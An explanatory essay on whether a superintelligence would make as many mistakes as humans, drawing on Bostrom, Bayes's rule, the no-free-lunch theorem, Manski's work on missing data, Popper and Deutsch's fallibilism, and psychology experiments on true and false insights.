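# Would a superintelligence make as many mistakes as humans? Inference, false beliefs, and speed against accuracy

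## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually imagined as a machine, that far outdoes the best human thinkers at nearly everything. Writers disagree about how often it would be wrong. Some hold that a mind far more intelligent than ours would still form false beliefs and make mistakes, perhaps as often as we do. Others think that a machine able to check its own work could make its errors so rare that nobody would ever see one.

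The standard definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those domains, and he excluded the chess computer Deep Blue because it was smart only at chess. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out that without the requirement of breadth, a dog that catches drug smugglers might qualify. The definition ranks minds against people, and a mind could rank far above every human and still be wrong quite often. The definition alone therefore doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would make as many mistakes as humans.

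### Why people expect the opposite

The idea that enough intelligence would leave no room for error is older than computers. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every body, and could analyse it all. For such an intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) quotes the passage as the most fundamental reason for assuming that a superintelligence could excel at anything, then argues against that assumption. The paper also mentions two simpler reasons for it, that it would be suspicious if humans were near the maximum possible intelligence and that machines already beat people at some tasks.

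A more recent argument starts from hardware. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows a thousand transistor steps in series for each neural spike and still estimates that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. Such a machine would also never sleep, and it could copy itself and pool what the copies learn. This argument is mostly about speed, which would reduce errors only if the machine used the extra time to check its answers and not just to produce more of them.

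Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence could answer questions of ethics, policy and long-term planning more accurately than humans, in so far as those questions have correct answers. His later book turns this into a rule of conduct. As EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises it, humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. This condition requires only that a superintelligence be right more often than we are. A mind that was right 90% of the time where we are right 80% of the time would meet it, despite getting one answer in ten wrong.

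### Ways of being wrong

One example can illustrate most of the terms. A sonar operator on a ship listens to echoes and has to decide which come from mines.

If a sonar operator has no idea what an echo is, she is ignorant. If she takes a mine for a rock and steers the ship over it, she has a false belief, meaning that she accepts and acts on a proposition that is not true. This distinction is harder to draw for machines, because it isn't obvious that a language model believes anything. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how to identify the beliefs and goals of AI systems, offers a workable test. A system that stably gives the same wrong answer probably has a false belief, while one whose answer changes when the question is repeated has no stable belief on the matter. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this condition "in-between believing"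 in people.

Her error rate is the share of her calls that are wrong on a stated set of tasks. If she makes six wrong calls in a hundred echoes, her error rate is 6%. The set of tasks has to be stated because the same operator will have a lower rate in a quiet harbour than in a storm.

Her errors come in two kinds. A false positive is a rock that she calls a mine, and a false negative is a mine that she calls a rock. She can always make fewer errors of one kind by accepting more of the other. If she calls every echo a mine, for example, she will never miss one. She can also abstain, which means declining to answer rather than risking a wrong answer, by marking the echo "unclear" and sending a diver. Anyone who then quotes her error rate has to say whether the hundred includes the unclear echoes.

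Calibration is how closely someone's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a sonar operator says she is 80% sure that each of fifty echoes is a mine, and forty turn out to be mines, she is well calibrated at that level, even though she was wrong about the other ten. Other people can use a well-calibrated operator's stated confidence to decide how far to trust her, but she may still make a great many mistakes.

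Bias and variance describe how errors behave when a task is repeated. Suppose the seabed is 50 metres down and her depth sounder gives 52, 54 and 56 metres on three tries. The average is 54, so the bias is 4 metres. The variance measures the scatter around 54. The average squared error (4, 16 and 36, so about 18.7) equals the bias squared (16) plus the variance (about 2.7). Averaging more tries reduces the error from variance but leaves the bias. *The Smarter AI Gets, the Less You Can Trust It*, an article on errors in AI systems, applies the same distinction to chatbots. A model that always gets one type of question wrong in the same way shows bias, and a model that answers the same question correctly three times and incorrectly twice shows variance. By the test for belief above, a stable false belief counts as bias, which is one reason false beliefs are harder to get rid of than slips.

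### Bayes's rule

How far should a piece of evidence move a belief? The standard answer is Bayes's rule, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. Write P(mine | alarm) for the probability that an echo comes from a mine, given that an automatic detector has sounded its alarm. Then

P(mine | alarm) = P(alarm | mine) × P(mine) / P(alarm)

The term P(mine) is the prior, the probability of a mine before anyone considers the alarm. Suppose 2% of echoes in these waters come from mines, and the detector goes off for 90% of mines and 5% of other echoes. Out of 1,000 echoes, 20 come from mines, and 18 of those set off the alarm. The other 980 echoes set off 49 alarms. So 18 of the 67 alarms are real, and the probability that an alarm means a mine is about 27%.

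If the ship were in a minefield where half of all echoes come from mines, the same alarm from the same detector would mean about a 95% chance of a mine.

A more intelligent listener who had only the alarm and the same prior should arrive at the same 27%. Doing the sum faster wouldn't help her. She could do better by getting more out of the raw echo than the detector does, by taking a second look, or by having a better estimate of how common mines are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information, though it uses "mistakes" to mean harmful outputs whose consequences the system did not foresee, which is narrower than error in general. Its main remedy is to make AI systems more capable, but that makes up for a lack of information only where the system can find what it is missing. The paper itself describes a system that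 decides badly because it has only digital records to go on.

### Four readings of the claim

"A superintelligence would be no less error-prone than humans" can mean any of the following, and people who argue about it often switch between these meanings.

- (a) It would not be infallible.
- (b) It would err as often as humans on the same tasks.
- (c) It would err as often as humans do, counting the tasks that it actually takes on.
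- (d) Its deepest theories would be as likely to be wrong as ours.

Reading (a) is weak, since one false belief in a billion years would make it true. It applies fallibilism, the view that any belief could be mistaken however well supported, to a new kind of mind. Hardly anyone in this debate denies it. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be more accurate than people, but he also warned in 2003 that artificial minds may risk kinds of mistake "that not even the most hapless human would make". According to a reader's 2020 summary of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he advises designers to aim for a machine reliable enough to recognise its own failings rather than a perfect one. One commenter on the 2025 essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* agreed that a superintelligence might err, but predicted that mistakes "will almost completely disappear" at some extreme level of intelligence.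 Those two claims are compatible, so establishing (a) tells us little about how often a superintelligence would err. Another commenter asked whether the flaw in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had done much to reduce humans' advantage over chimpanzees, apparently to suggest that a mind can make mistakes and still be far more capable than another.

A related mistake is to infer "not much better than us" from "not omniscient". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objected that these are separate claims, and that there is ample room above humans even if there is a limit on performance. That seems right. By Heninger and Johnson's own account, a task has little headroom above humans if it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. They grant that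 many tasks are neither.

Reading (b), that machines must err as often as people on the same tasks, is a strong claim because a single sound counterexample refutes it. For some tasks it is already false. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes neural networks that, after training on sonar signals, could tell submarines, mines and sea life apart more accurately than human experts. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports experiments in which people and language models guessed the next word or piece of a word in ordinary web text. People did worse than even a small model of roughly the quality of GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT series, both in how often their first guess was right and in how well they assigned probabilities to the possible answers. This is weaker evidence than the sonar case, since nobody spends a career learning to guess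 the next word.

Some evidence points the other way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the performance of today's general-purpose systems as "jagged". Systems that do well at complex work also invent citations, miscount the objects in a picture, and lose accuracy on maths problems when someone inserts an irrelevant detail. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example of the last failure from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's are on the small side. The total is 190, because size doesn't affect the count, but a solver who subtracts the five small kiwis gets 185. In 2025 the Apple researchers found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this.

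These failures are evidence against the view that current machines are reliable on all tasks. They give much less support to (b). The kiwi test compared models with their own performance on clean problems, not with human experts. A machine that consistently failed such tests would also have trouble meeting Bostrom's definition, since accuracy is a large part of "performance" in most domains.

That is not quite the whole of it, however, so (b) remains possible. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the third chapter of Bostrom's book, distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does what a human does but faster, from a collective one, made up of many smaller minds, and a quality one, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't. A pure speed superintelligence that used its whole advantage to answer more questions could be exactly as likely as a human to get each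 one wrong. It would then make a human lifetime's worth of mistakes in a few days. The definition permits this, though it is doubtful that any real system would choose to work that way.

Reading (c) can be true even if (b) is false. Suppose a team of human experts attempts 100 problems and gets 20 wrong, while a machine attempts the same 100 and gets one wrong. The machine then moves on to 1,000 problems that no human team could start on, and gets 200 of them wrong. On the shared problems, it made one-twentieth as many mistakes as the experts. On its new work, its error rate is 20%, the same as theirs, and it has made ten times as many mistakes. These numbers are invented, and whether (c) is true depends on whether a superintelligence would keep moving to problems at the edge of its ability. It might prefer to stay with problems it nearly always gets right.

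Reading (d) is about theories rather than answers. For more than a thousand years, astronomers used Ptolemy's system, in which the sun and planets circle the Earth. They steadily improved its predictions by adding epicycles, which are circles that move along other circles. Copernicus then put the sun at the center, and after Kepler reworked his system, it was simpler than Ptolemy's and predicted better. Bostrom uses this story to argue that a simple mechanism may exist even if we haven't found it yet. But the story also shows that a false theory can have a low error rate. An astronomer in 1400 could correctly predict where Mars would appear next month while believing that it circled the Earth. According to (d), a superintelligence's best physics would be in the same position as Ptolemy's astronomy, and our own physics may be in that position now.

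Nearly everyone concedes (a), and (b) is already false in places, so the dispute is mainly about (c) and (d), which are also the hardest to test. A shared exam can settle (b). To settle (c), someone would have to record everything the machine attempted and find out how each attempt turned out, including those no human can mark. There is no answer key for (d), because people learn that a deep theory was false only when someone finds its flaw or a better theory.

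Several sources support the view that a superintelligence would make mistakes. The mathematician Alan Turing argued in 1947 that if we expect a machine to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent. The physicist David Deutsch says in Nautilus' *David Deutsch Explains Why It's Good To Be Wrong* that "error is unavoidable in the growth of knowledge". He also holds, according to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, that an AI would not differ from us in kind. Heninger and Johnson argue that a superintelligence would make mistakes because no intellect could predict some physical systems for long. The 2025 essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* argues that it would do so because there will always be harder problems. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the narrower claim that machines of the present type will not beat humans at choosing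 credible assumptions when data are missing, and leaves open that some future type might. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving gives the fullest statement of the opposite view in *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, where he argues that a machine which designed itself could make no errors whenever it wanted to, "with arbitrarily high probability".

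## Why sound reasoning from evidence can end in false beliefs

If you put points on the edge of a circle and join every pair with a straight line, two points divide the circle into 2 regions, three into 4, four into 8 and five into 16. Six points give at most 31 regions, although the earlier results strongly suggest 32.

The same evidence can fit several hypotheses, which philosophers call underdetermination, so a person who reasons faultlessly from it can still settle on a false one. For example, joining two, three, four and five points on a circle with straight lines divides it into at most 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. These numbers fit the rule that each new point doubles the count, which predicts 32 regions for six points. They also fit a more complicated formula that gives 31, the correct answer. Someone who predicted 32 would have been wrong without making a mistake in reasoning.

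In geometry, a more intelligent reasoner can avoid the error by proving the right formula instead of trusting the pattern, or by drawing the sixth point and counting. Outside mathematics there is usually no proof, and sometimes there is no further case to check. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, gives climate science as an example. The Earth has had only one climate history, and nobody can rerun it. Several models fit that history reasonably well but differ widely in their forecasts of future warming. The coming decades will probably rule some of these models out, but governments have to make decisions before then.

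A longer record would not remove the problem entirely. "The sky is always blue by day" and "the sky is blue by day until next Tuesday, then green" fit every observation so far equally well. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this kind of point in 1954. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) sums up the lesson that people can always find more than one pattern in the past, and that these patterns lead to different predictions.

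A superintelligence would probably think of more hypotheses than we do. This would remove one common cause of false belief, failing to think of the true explanation. But it would still have to decide how seriously to take each hypothesis, and Dominitz and Manski suggest that intelligence might consist largely in getting this right. A reasoner who considers too few possibilities shows what they call "incredible certitude", while one who considers too many gives up beliefs she has good reason to hold.

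### The no-free-lunch theorem

Evidence alone can't settle the choice between hypotheses that fit it equally well. In the eighteenth century the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies expecting past patterns to continue. The obvious answer, that they usually have, assumes what it is supposed to justify. In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert expressed a version of this worry mathematically. He proved that, averaged over all possible problems, every method of learning from examples does equally well on cases it hasn't seen.

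Suppose a ship's sonar has found three objects on the seabed, A, B and C. Divers have inspected A and B, and the crew must guess whether C is a mine. There are eight possible combinations of mines and non-mines among the three objects. One sailor expects more of the same, so he guesses that C is whatever B was. Another always guesses the opposite of B.

| Is A a mine? | Is B a mine? | Is C a mine? | Guess "same as B" | Guess "opposite of B" |
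|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each sailor is right in four of the eight cases, and any other rule would get the same score. Whatever the divers report about A and B, two cases remain, one in which C is a mine and one in which it isn't, and a guess can match only one of them. A machine would also be right in only four cases, however long it thought about A and B.

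Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an example in which someone tries to predict each morning, for three days, whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

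The theorem also covers ways of choosing between learning methods. In a procedure called cross-validation, scientists hold back some of their data, test several methods on it, and use the one that does best. Wolpert (2020) notes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that a scientist who always picked the method that did worst would do just as well, averaged over all possible problems.

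If this showed that a superintelligence would err as often as humans on the same tasks, it would also show that humans do no better than a tossed coin. Yet a crew that has found two mines in a row and steers around the third object will probably survive longer than a crew that decides by tossing a coin.

### Why better priors help

The average in the table counts all eight rows equally, which amounts to assuming that a coin toss decides whether C is a mine, whatever the divers report about A and B. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out how odd this assumption is. It implies that if the sky has been blue for 1,000 years, it is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. It isn't surprising that all learners do equally well in such a world, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald, quoting an earlier description, call "a uniformly random universe, in which learning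 is impossible".

Real mines are different because people lay them, often in rows. If A and B are mines and C lies on the same line, C is probably a mine too. A learner that knows how navies lay minefields has a better prior than one that doesn't, so it will make fewer mistakes about C from the same two reports.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tried to measure whether the rest of the world is as orderly as a minefield. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A one-line program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, but for a million coin tosses there is almost never a program much shorter than the list of results. The chance that some program is at least 20 digits shorter than the random string of 0s and 1s it produces is at most about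 one in 500,000.

Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on standard datasets of tables and pictures, then used the trained networks to compress the labels. In most cases the compressed labels took up much less space than a plain list would have, so the labels were far from random. They also converted tables about subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for recognising pictures. The networks still generalised to new cases, although the images had no meaningful layout. They also found that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, assigned higher probabilities to number sequences that a short formula can generate, and that this bias was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. In this family of models, at least, the more capable ones were more biased towards the kind of order that real data contain.

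This is good evidence that the world is not a random draw, but the sample may make the world look more orderly than it is, because people tend to collect and label data where they already expect to find a pattern. Problems that no one has solved may have less order, or order that is harder to find, and a superintelligence might spend much of its time on those.

Wolpert replies that he doesn't claim all problems are equally likely, and he warns readers not to take the theorem as recommending that assumption. He argues that knowing the world is not random doesn't by itself tell anyone which method to use. For every orderly world in which the sailor who expects more of the same does better, there is another in which his contrary shipmate does. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has replaced the assumption that all arrangements of mines are equally likely with the assumption that all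 kinds of world are, and that he has given no good reason for either.

Their criticism seems sound, but a weaker result still holds. Any fixed method of getting from data to conclusions does badly in some situation where another method does well. If a navy alternated mines with harmless decoys, "same as B" would fail every time, while "opposite of B" would always work. A clever learner would notice the alternation and switch, but its rule for when to switch is also a method, so some other arrangement would defeat it.

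Every learner therefore needs assumptions that the data do not supply. A common one is that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Solomonoff's ideal predictor, a mathematical model of perfect learning, has this assumption built in. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes one modern form of this preference for simplicity as "a special and substantive assumption" about which models are good. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) observes that people commonly defend such assumptions by pointing to earlier cases where they worked. This defense raises Hume's problem again. Dominitz and Manski know of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are true more often, and add that the simplest climate model need not be the most credible.

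A superintelligence's assumptions could still fit the world much better than ours do, because the theorem rules out only a learner whose assumptions could never fail.

### When part of the evidence is missing

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question, and 300 don't answer. Of the other 700, 420 say yes. What share of all 1,000 would say yes?

If all 300 silent people would have said no, the share is 420 out of 1,000, or 42%. If they would all have said yes, it is 720 out of 1,000, or 72%. Dominitz and Manski give a general formula for problems like this. Write γ for the share of silent people who would have said yes. Then

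true share = 0.6 × 0.7 + γ × 0.3 = 0.42 + 0.3γ

0.6 is the share of yes answers among the people who answered, 0.7 is the share who answered, and 0.3 is the share who didn't. Since γ could be anything from 0 to 1, the true share of yes could be anywhere from 42% to 72%.

No amount of computation can narrow this range, because the answers contain no information about γ. A bigger poll wouldn't narrow it either. If the pollster asked a million people and 30% stayed silent, the range would still be 30 points wide. But if interviewers went back and got answers from 200 of the 300 people who stayed silent in the original poll, the range would shrink to 10 points.

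The pollster can also assume that silent people differ from the others by at most 10 percentage points. Then γ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the true share lies between 57% and 63%. If the pollster assumes they don't differ at all, the true share is exactly 60%. But stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility".

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question, and 420 of the 700 who answer say yes. She doesn't know how the other 300 would have answered, so if she reports that between 42% and 72% of the 1,000 would say yes, she is correct. If she reports 60%, she is assuming that those 300 would have answered like the rest. The true share is 48% if only 60 of them would have said yes, and she has then wrongly reported a majority even though her arithmetic is correct.

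Real polls are much worse than this example. Dominitz and Manski describe US polling from May 2024 in which fewer than 1.4% of people responded and 54.4% of those supported Donald Trump. Without any assumptions about the people who didn't respond, his support among all voters could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Pollsters can get some evidence about those people by comparing old polls with election results, as one study did for 4,221 polls from 1998 to 2014. But Dominitz and Manski warn that such comparisons are useful only to the extent that current elections resemble past ones.

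Some data are impossible to collect. If a patient takes drug A, nobody can observe what drug B would have done for her at that moment. An ideal randomised trial can still estimate the average difference between the drugs, because assigning them at random makes the two groups alike on average. In actual trials, patients skip doses or drop out, so those who complete each treatment may no longer be alike.

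Dominitz and Manski base their doubts about present machines on published research. The machine-learning methods they found there handle gaps in data much as statisticians have long done, for example by deleting incomplete records or inserting invented values. These methods generally assume that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. Dominitz and Manski grant that companies may have better, secret methods, and that a future machine might find an approach no human can now imagine, much as people in the nineteenth century could not yet comprehend relativity.

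Their mathematical point holds for any mind, since nobody can deduce γ from answers that contain no information about it. Their comparison between machines and humans is weaker, because it rests on a review of methods. They don't give a machine and a group of experts the same incomplete data and check whose assumptions are closer to the truth. A superintelligence might also be much better at finding new data, such as records about the people who never answer polls.

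### More data and spurious patterns

Dirk Helbing (2015), in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, argues that even a machine that had read everything would still have such problems. He expects an artificial intelligence based on deep learning to see spurious correlations sometimes, as our own brains do, and probably to have some prejudices. He also mentions overfitting, which means treating random patterns in the data as real.

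More data can lead a reasoner to accept more false links. Suppose a machine compares umbrella sales with 1,000 unrelated quantities, and accepts any link at least as strong as chance would produce less than 5% of the time. It will accept about 50 false links. Skill reduces this error, because a careful analyst demands stronger evidence when she makes more comparisons.

Skill at reasoning helps less when a real pattern stops holding. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of flu from people's Google searches. Helbing reports that its predictions were poor, partly because advertisements influenced what people searched for and partly because the search algorithms kept changing.

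Helbing then imagines two identical superintelligent machines in different places. They don't receive exactly the same information, so they learn different things and sometimes reach different conclusions. The mine detector from the previous section shows how this could happen without either machine making a mistake. Suppose one machine has worked in waters where 2% of echoes come from mines, and the other in a minefield where half of them do. If both are sent to a new sea and the same alarm sounds, the first will estimate the chance of a mine at about 27%, and the second at about 95%.

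The two machines would soon agree if they pooled their records, which machines could do far more easily than people can. But the pooled records wouldn't cover the new sea either. Helbing concludes that superintelligence doesn't guarantee truth. That supports the claim that a superintelligence could be wrong, but he doesn't estimate how often it would be.

### Fallibilism from Popper to Deutsch

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that every source of knowledge can mislead us. He thought people should ask, "How can we hope to detect and eliminate error?" rather than look for a source that never misleads. His answer was conjecture and criticism, in which people guess at explanations and then try to refute them with arguments and experiments. A good theory is one that has survived these attempts so far.

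Building on Popper, Deutsch writes in Nautilus that error would be everywhere even if our senses were as sharp as the Hubble telescope and our minds as logical as a computer. He imagines a believer who thinks the pope is infallible when making certain formal declarations, and who hears him declare that there is no force of gravity. The believer may have mistaken a rehearsal for a formal declaration, or mistranslated the Latin. Anyone with an infallible source still has to recognise and interpret it, and can get both wrong. The same would be true of a machine with one perfect component, because the rest of the machine would have to determine when to rely on it.

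Deutsch also thinks that this will never end. In a 2015 interview with Nautilus, he gave the example of general relativity replacing Newton's theory. He said that because progress has no limit, we will always know very little of what there is to know. If so, a superintelligence's deepest theories would always be due for replacement, just as ours are. This is the best support that fallibilism gives to any version of the claim. But it supports only a claim about theories, and a replaced theory can still give excellent answers, as Newton's does for engineers.

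The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* compares Deutsch's ideas with those of people who treat Bayes's rule as a general guide to belief. Deutsch objects that the rule doesn't create new theories, that priors are often arbitrary, and that a theory doesn't become more likely because evidence agrees with it. The no-free-lunch theorem partly supports his objection about priors. His objection about evidence is harder to accept as a guide to action, because a woman with a positive cancer test has good reason to think cancer more likely than she did before. The essay accepts Bayes's rule for statistical questions like hers, though its author is unsure what Deutsch would say about her case.

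### Equal reach and equal error rates

Deutsch has another argument that bears more directly on how machines compare with humans. It starts from the theory of computation, which says that one general-purpose computer can do whatever another can, given enough time and memory. He thinks explaining works in a similar way, so any being able to create explanations can in principle understand anything that can be explained. On this view, humans are "universal explainers". According to *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, he regards the idea of truths forever beyond our understanding as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

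An AI could therefore never have an idea that humans are inherently unable to grasp. Deutsch concludes in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal". In the same paragraph, he makes the large concession that machines could do the existing kind of human thinking faster and with more working memory. A reader quotes the whole paragraph in the comments on *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (Häggström, 2022), a blog post by the mathematician Olle Häggström.

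Humans may not be universal explainers, since a mind might be limited like a computer that could run any program but has only a few installed. Even if Deutsch is right that they are, his argument is about which truths a mind could eventually reach, while an error rate concerns particular tasks, usually with a deadline. A patient person with a pencil can multiply any two numbers that a computer can, but over a thousand twelve-digit multiplications, the person will almost certainly make mistakes and the computer almost certainly won't.

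Deutsch holds that all people are universal explainers, but he also says that a doctor knows more about your illness than a passing hobo does. The doctor will therefore misdiagnose fewer patients. If being universal explainers doesn't give two humans the same error rate, there is no reason to expect it to give a human and a machine the same one.

Häggström criticized Deutsch's argument in a footnote to his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*. He wrote that even if human understanding has no limit, we have plenty of shortcomings now, and Deutsch's theory doesn't rule out robots that could defeat us. Military superiority, he argued, would surely be an important inequality between the two sides. In the comments he added that, by Deutsch's reasoning, he could not lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, because both of them are universal explainers.

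The commenter protested that Deutsch never argued that robots couldn't wipe us out, and seems to be right. In his paragraph, Deutsch denies that there could be a superhuman kind of mind, and doesn't discuss who would win a war. But the chess example still counts against the phrase "in every important sense". Carlsen and Häggström can both understand every rule of chess and every explanation of a good move, but Carlsen would make far fewer bad moves.

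Deutsch could reply that people will add to their own speed and memory, and he does expect add-ons for the brain. Häggström with a chess program would beat Carlsen without one. Comparing a machine with an equally well-equipped human is fairer, but it would not show that humans as they are now make about as many mistakes as the machine.

Speed and memory matter on Popper's account too. If people remove errors by criticising their guesses, a mind that can make a thousand criticisms in the time we need for one should remove more errors before it has to act. A mind with more working memory could notice that something on page 900 contradicts something on page 3. The commenter on Häggström's blog also quoted an admirer of Deutsch's book, who estimated that an AI with a thousand times the computing power of a human brain would be very roughly as good as a thousand people working on a problem, meaning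 to show how ordinary such a machine would be. A thousand people checking a bridge design will usually find mistakes that one engineer would miss, so the estimate also suggests that the AI would miss fewer mistakes than one person.

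## How insight and false inference come from the same process

In 1596 the astronomer Johannes Kepler proposed that the five regular solids, including the cube, fit between the orbits of the six known planets and explain the distances between them. He later proposed that the moon's pull causes the tides. Both ideas linked seemingly unrelated things and fitted some of the facts, but only the one about the tides was right.

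Insight often means seeing a link like this before there is much evidence for it. A mind that links distant ideas more readily should find more real connections that others miss, but also more connections that don't exist. A superintelligence would presumably have more insight than any human, so by this argument it might also draw more false inferences. Irving accepts part of this in *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, where he expects future AIs to associate ideas that are even less related than the ones we associate, though he thinks they could correct the resulting mistakes.

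Psychologists have tested whether true and false insights come from the same process. They have much less evidence on whether a mind that has more true insights must also have more false ones.

### How often sudden solutions are right

Some people find the word that goes with "crab", "pine" and "sauce" by trying candidates one by one until they reach "apple", while for others the answer simply comes to mind. *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments in which people tried to solve word and picture puzzles. After each answer, they reported whether it had come by insight or by step-by-step analysis.

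The experiment with three-word puzzles had 38 participants, according to Scientific American's *Can You Trust a Eureka Moment?* Insight answers were right 94% of the time, compared with 78% for analytic answers. The gap was wider when people had to recognise an object in a scrambled picture. Otto's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* reports that insight answers on this task were right 78% of the time and analytic answers 42%.

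Salvi and colleagues suggest that an insight arrives all at once or not at all, whereas someone working step by step can stop halfway and guess. In support, they found that people who relied on insight were more likely to run out of time than to give a wrong answer. People had only 15 or 16 seconds for each puzzle, and answers given to the word puzzles in the last five seconds were wrong 34% of the time, compared with 10% for quicker answers. People working step by step might have been more accurate without the deadline.

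Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021) found the same advantage in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, which tested about 430 people on three kinds of puzzle. On puzzles of the "crab, pine, sauce" type, 63% of insight answers were right, compared with 38% of analytic ones. On another type, 38% of insight answers and 19% of analytic ones were right, so insight answers were right twice as often but still mostly wrong.

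Sudden answers to three-word puzzles were right 94% of the time in one study and 63% in another. People can treat the feeling of insight as evidence that an answer is right, but how likely the answer is to be right varies.

### False insights

Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, showed 70 students short films of magic tricks and asked how the magician had done them. After each solution, the students rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they had felt an "aha" moment. Nobody told them whether they were right. The students proposed 654 correct solutions and 1,124 wrong ones.

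Correct solutions had an average aha rating of 66.5 and wrong ones 52.3, so the feeling carried some information. But 417 of the wrong solutions, or 37%, scored higher than the average correct one. If half of the correct solutions, 327 of them, also scored above that average, then a student who believed only solutions with ratings that high would have been wrong 56% of the time (417 of 744). That is not much better than the 63% error rate for all the solutions.

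In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) set out to cause false insights. In their first experiment, 150 students studied lists of ten related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solved four anagrams after each list. One of the four was a trap. After the gardening words, for example, it contained the letters of ENDANGER, arranged to look like GARDENER. Students gave a wrong answer and reported an aha moment on 37% of the traps, compared with 7% to 9% of the other anagrams.

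A second experiment, with 150 people online, tested the two parts of the trap separately. People had false insights on 24% of the traps when they had studied related words and the letters also resembled the wrong answer. The rate was 12% with related words but randomly scrambled letters, 7% with misleading letters but an unrelated list, and 9% with neither. The trap worked best when people already had the idea of gardening in mind and the letters seemed to match it.

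The same preparation seems to have helped people when the answer really was related to the list. Among those who saw the lookalike arrangements, people who had studied related words solved 57% of the anagrams whose answers fitted the theme but weren't on the list, compared with 48% for people who had studied random words. On the traps, people who had studied related words did worse, with 27% correct compared with 35%. These differences are small, and the groups had about 40 people each, but we would expect this pattern if a single habit of association produces both the successes and the failures. Grimmer and colleagues tentatively conclude that false insights come from the same general processes as true ones.

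Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, cast doubt on whether an aha marks the moment when someone sees a problem in a new way. They gave 377 students four puzzles about moving matchsticks or coins and asked for the first move that came to mind. If an aha marked that moment, the strongest ahas should have followed a wrong first move. Instead, students reported the strongest ahas when their first move had been right. Wiley and Miller suggest that people infer an aha from other things, such as the pleasure of finishing or how easily the answer came. They also concede that some students may have rethought the problem before reporting a first move.

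If Wiley and Miller are right, a study that records only aha moments provides more evidence about the feeling of being right than about where ideas come from. This objection applies less to the anagram experiments, because they changed which ideas came to people's minds and then counted the wrong answers.

### When the feeling attaches to something else

An aha can also make people believe a claim unrelated to what they have just worked out. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) asked 300 people to judge statements in which one word was an anagram, such as "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea". *Eureka moments have a “dark side”* (Warren, 2019) reports that there were 26 statements, half of them false, and that people had 20 seconds for each anagram before they saw the answer. They solved about 60% of the anagrams and reported an aha on 39% of trials.

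People rated a statement as more likely to be true if they had solved an anagram of one of its words. The effect was larger, about 0.63 standard deviations, when they also had an aha moment. It occurred with both true and false statements, even though solving an anagram of "Indonesia", for example, is no evidence that Indonesia owns the Cocos Islands, which belong to Australia.

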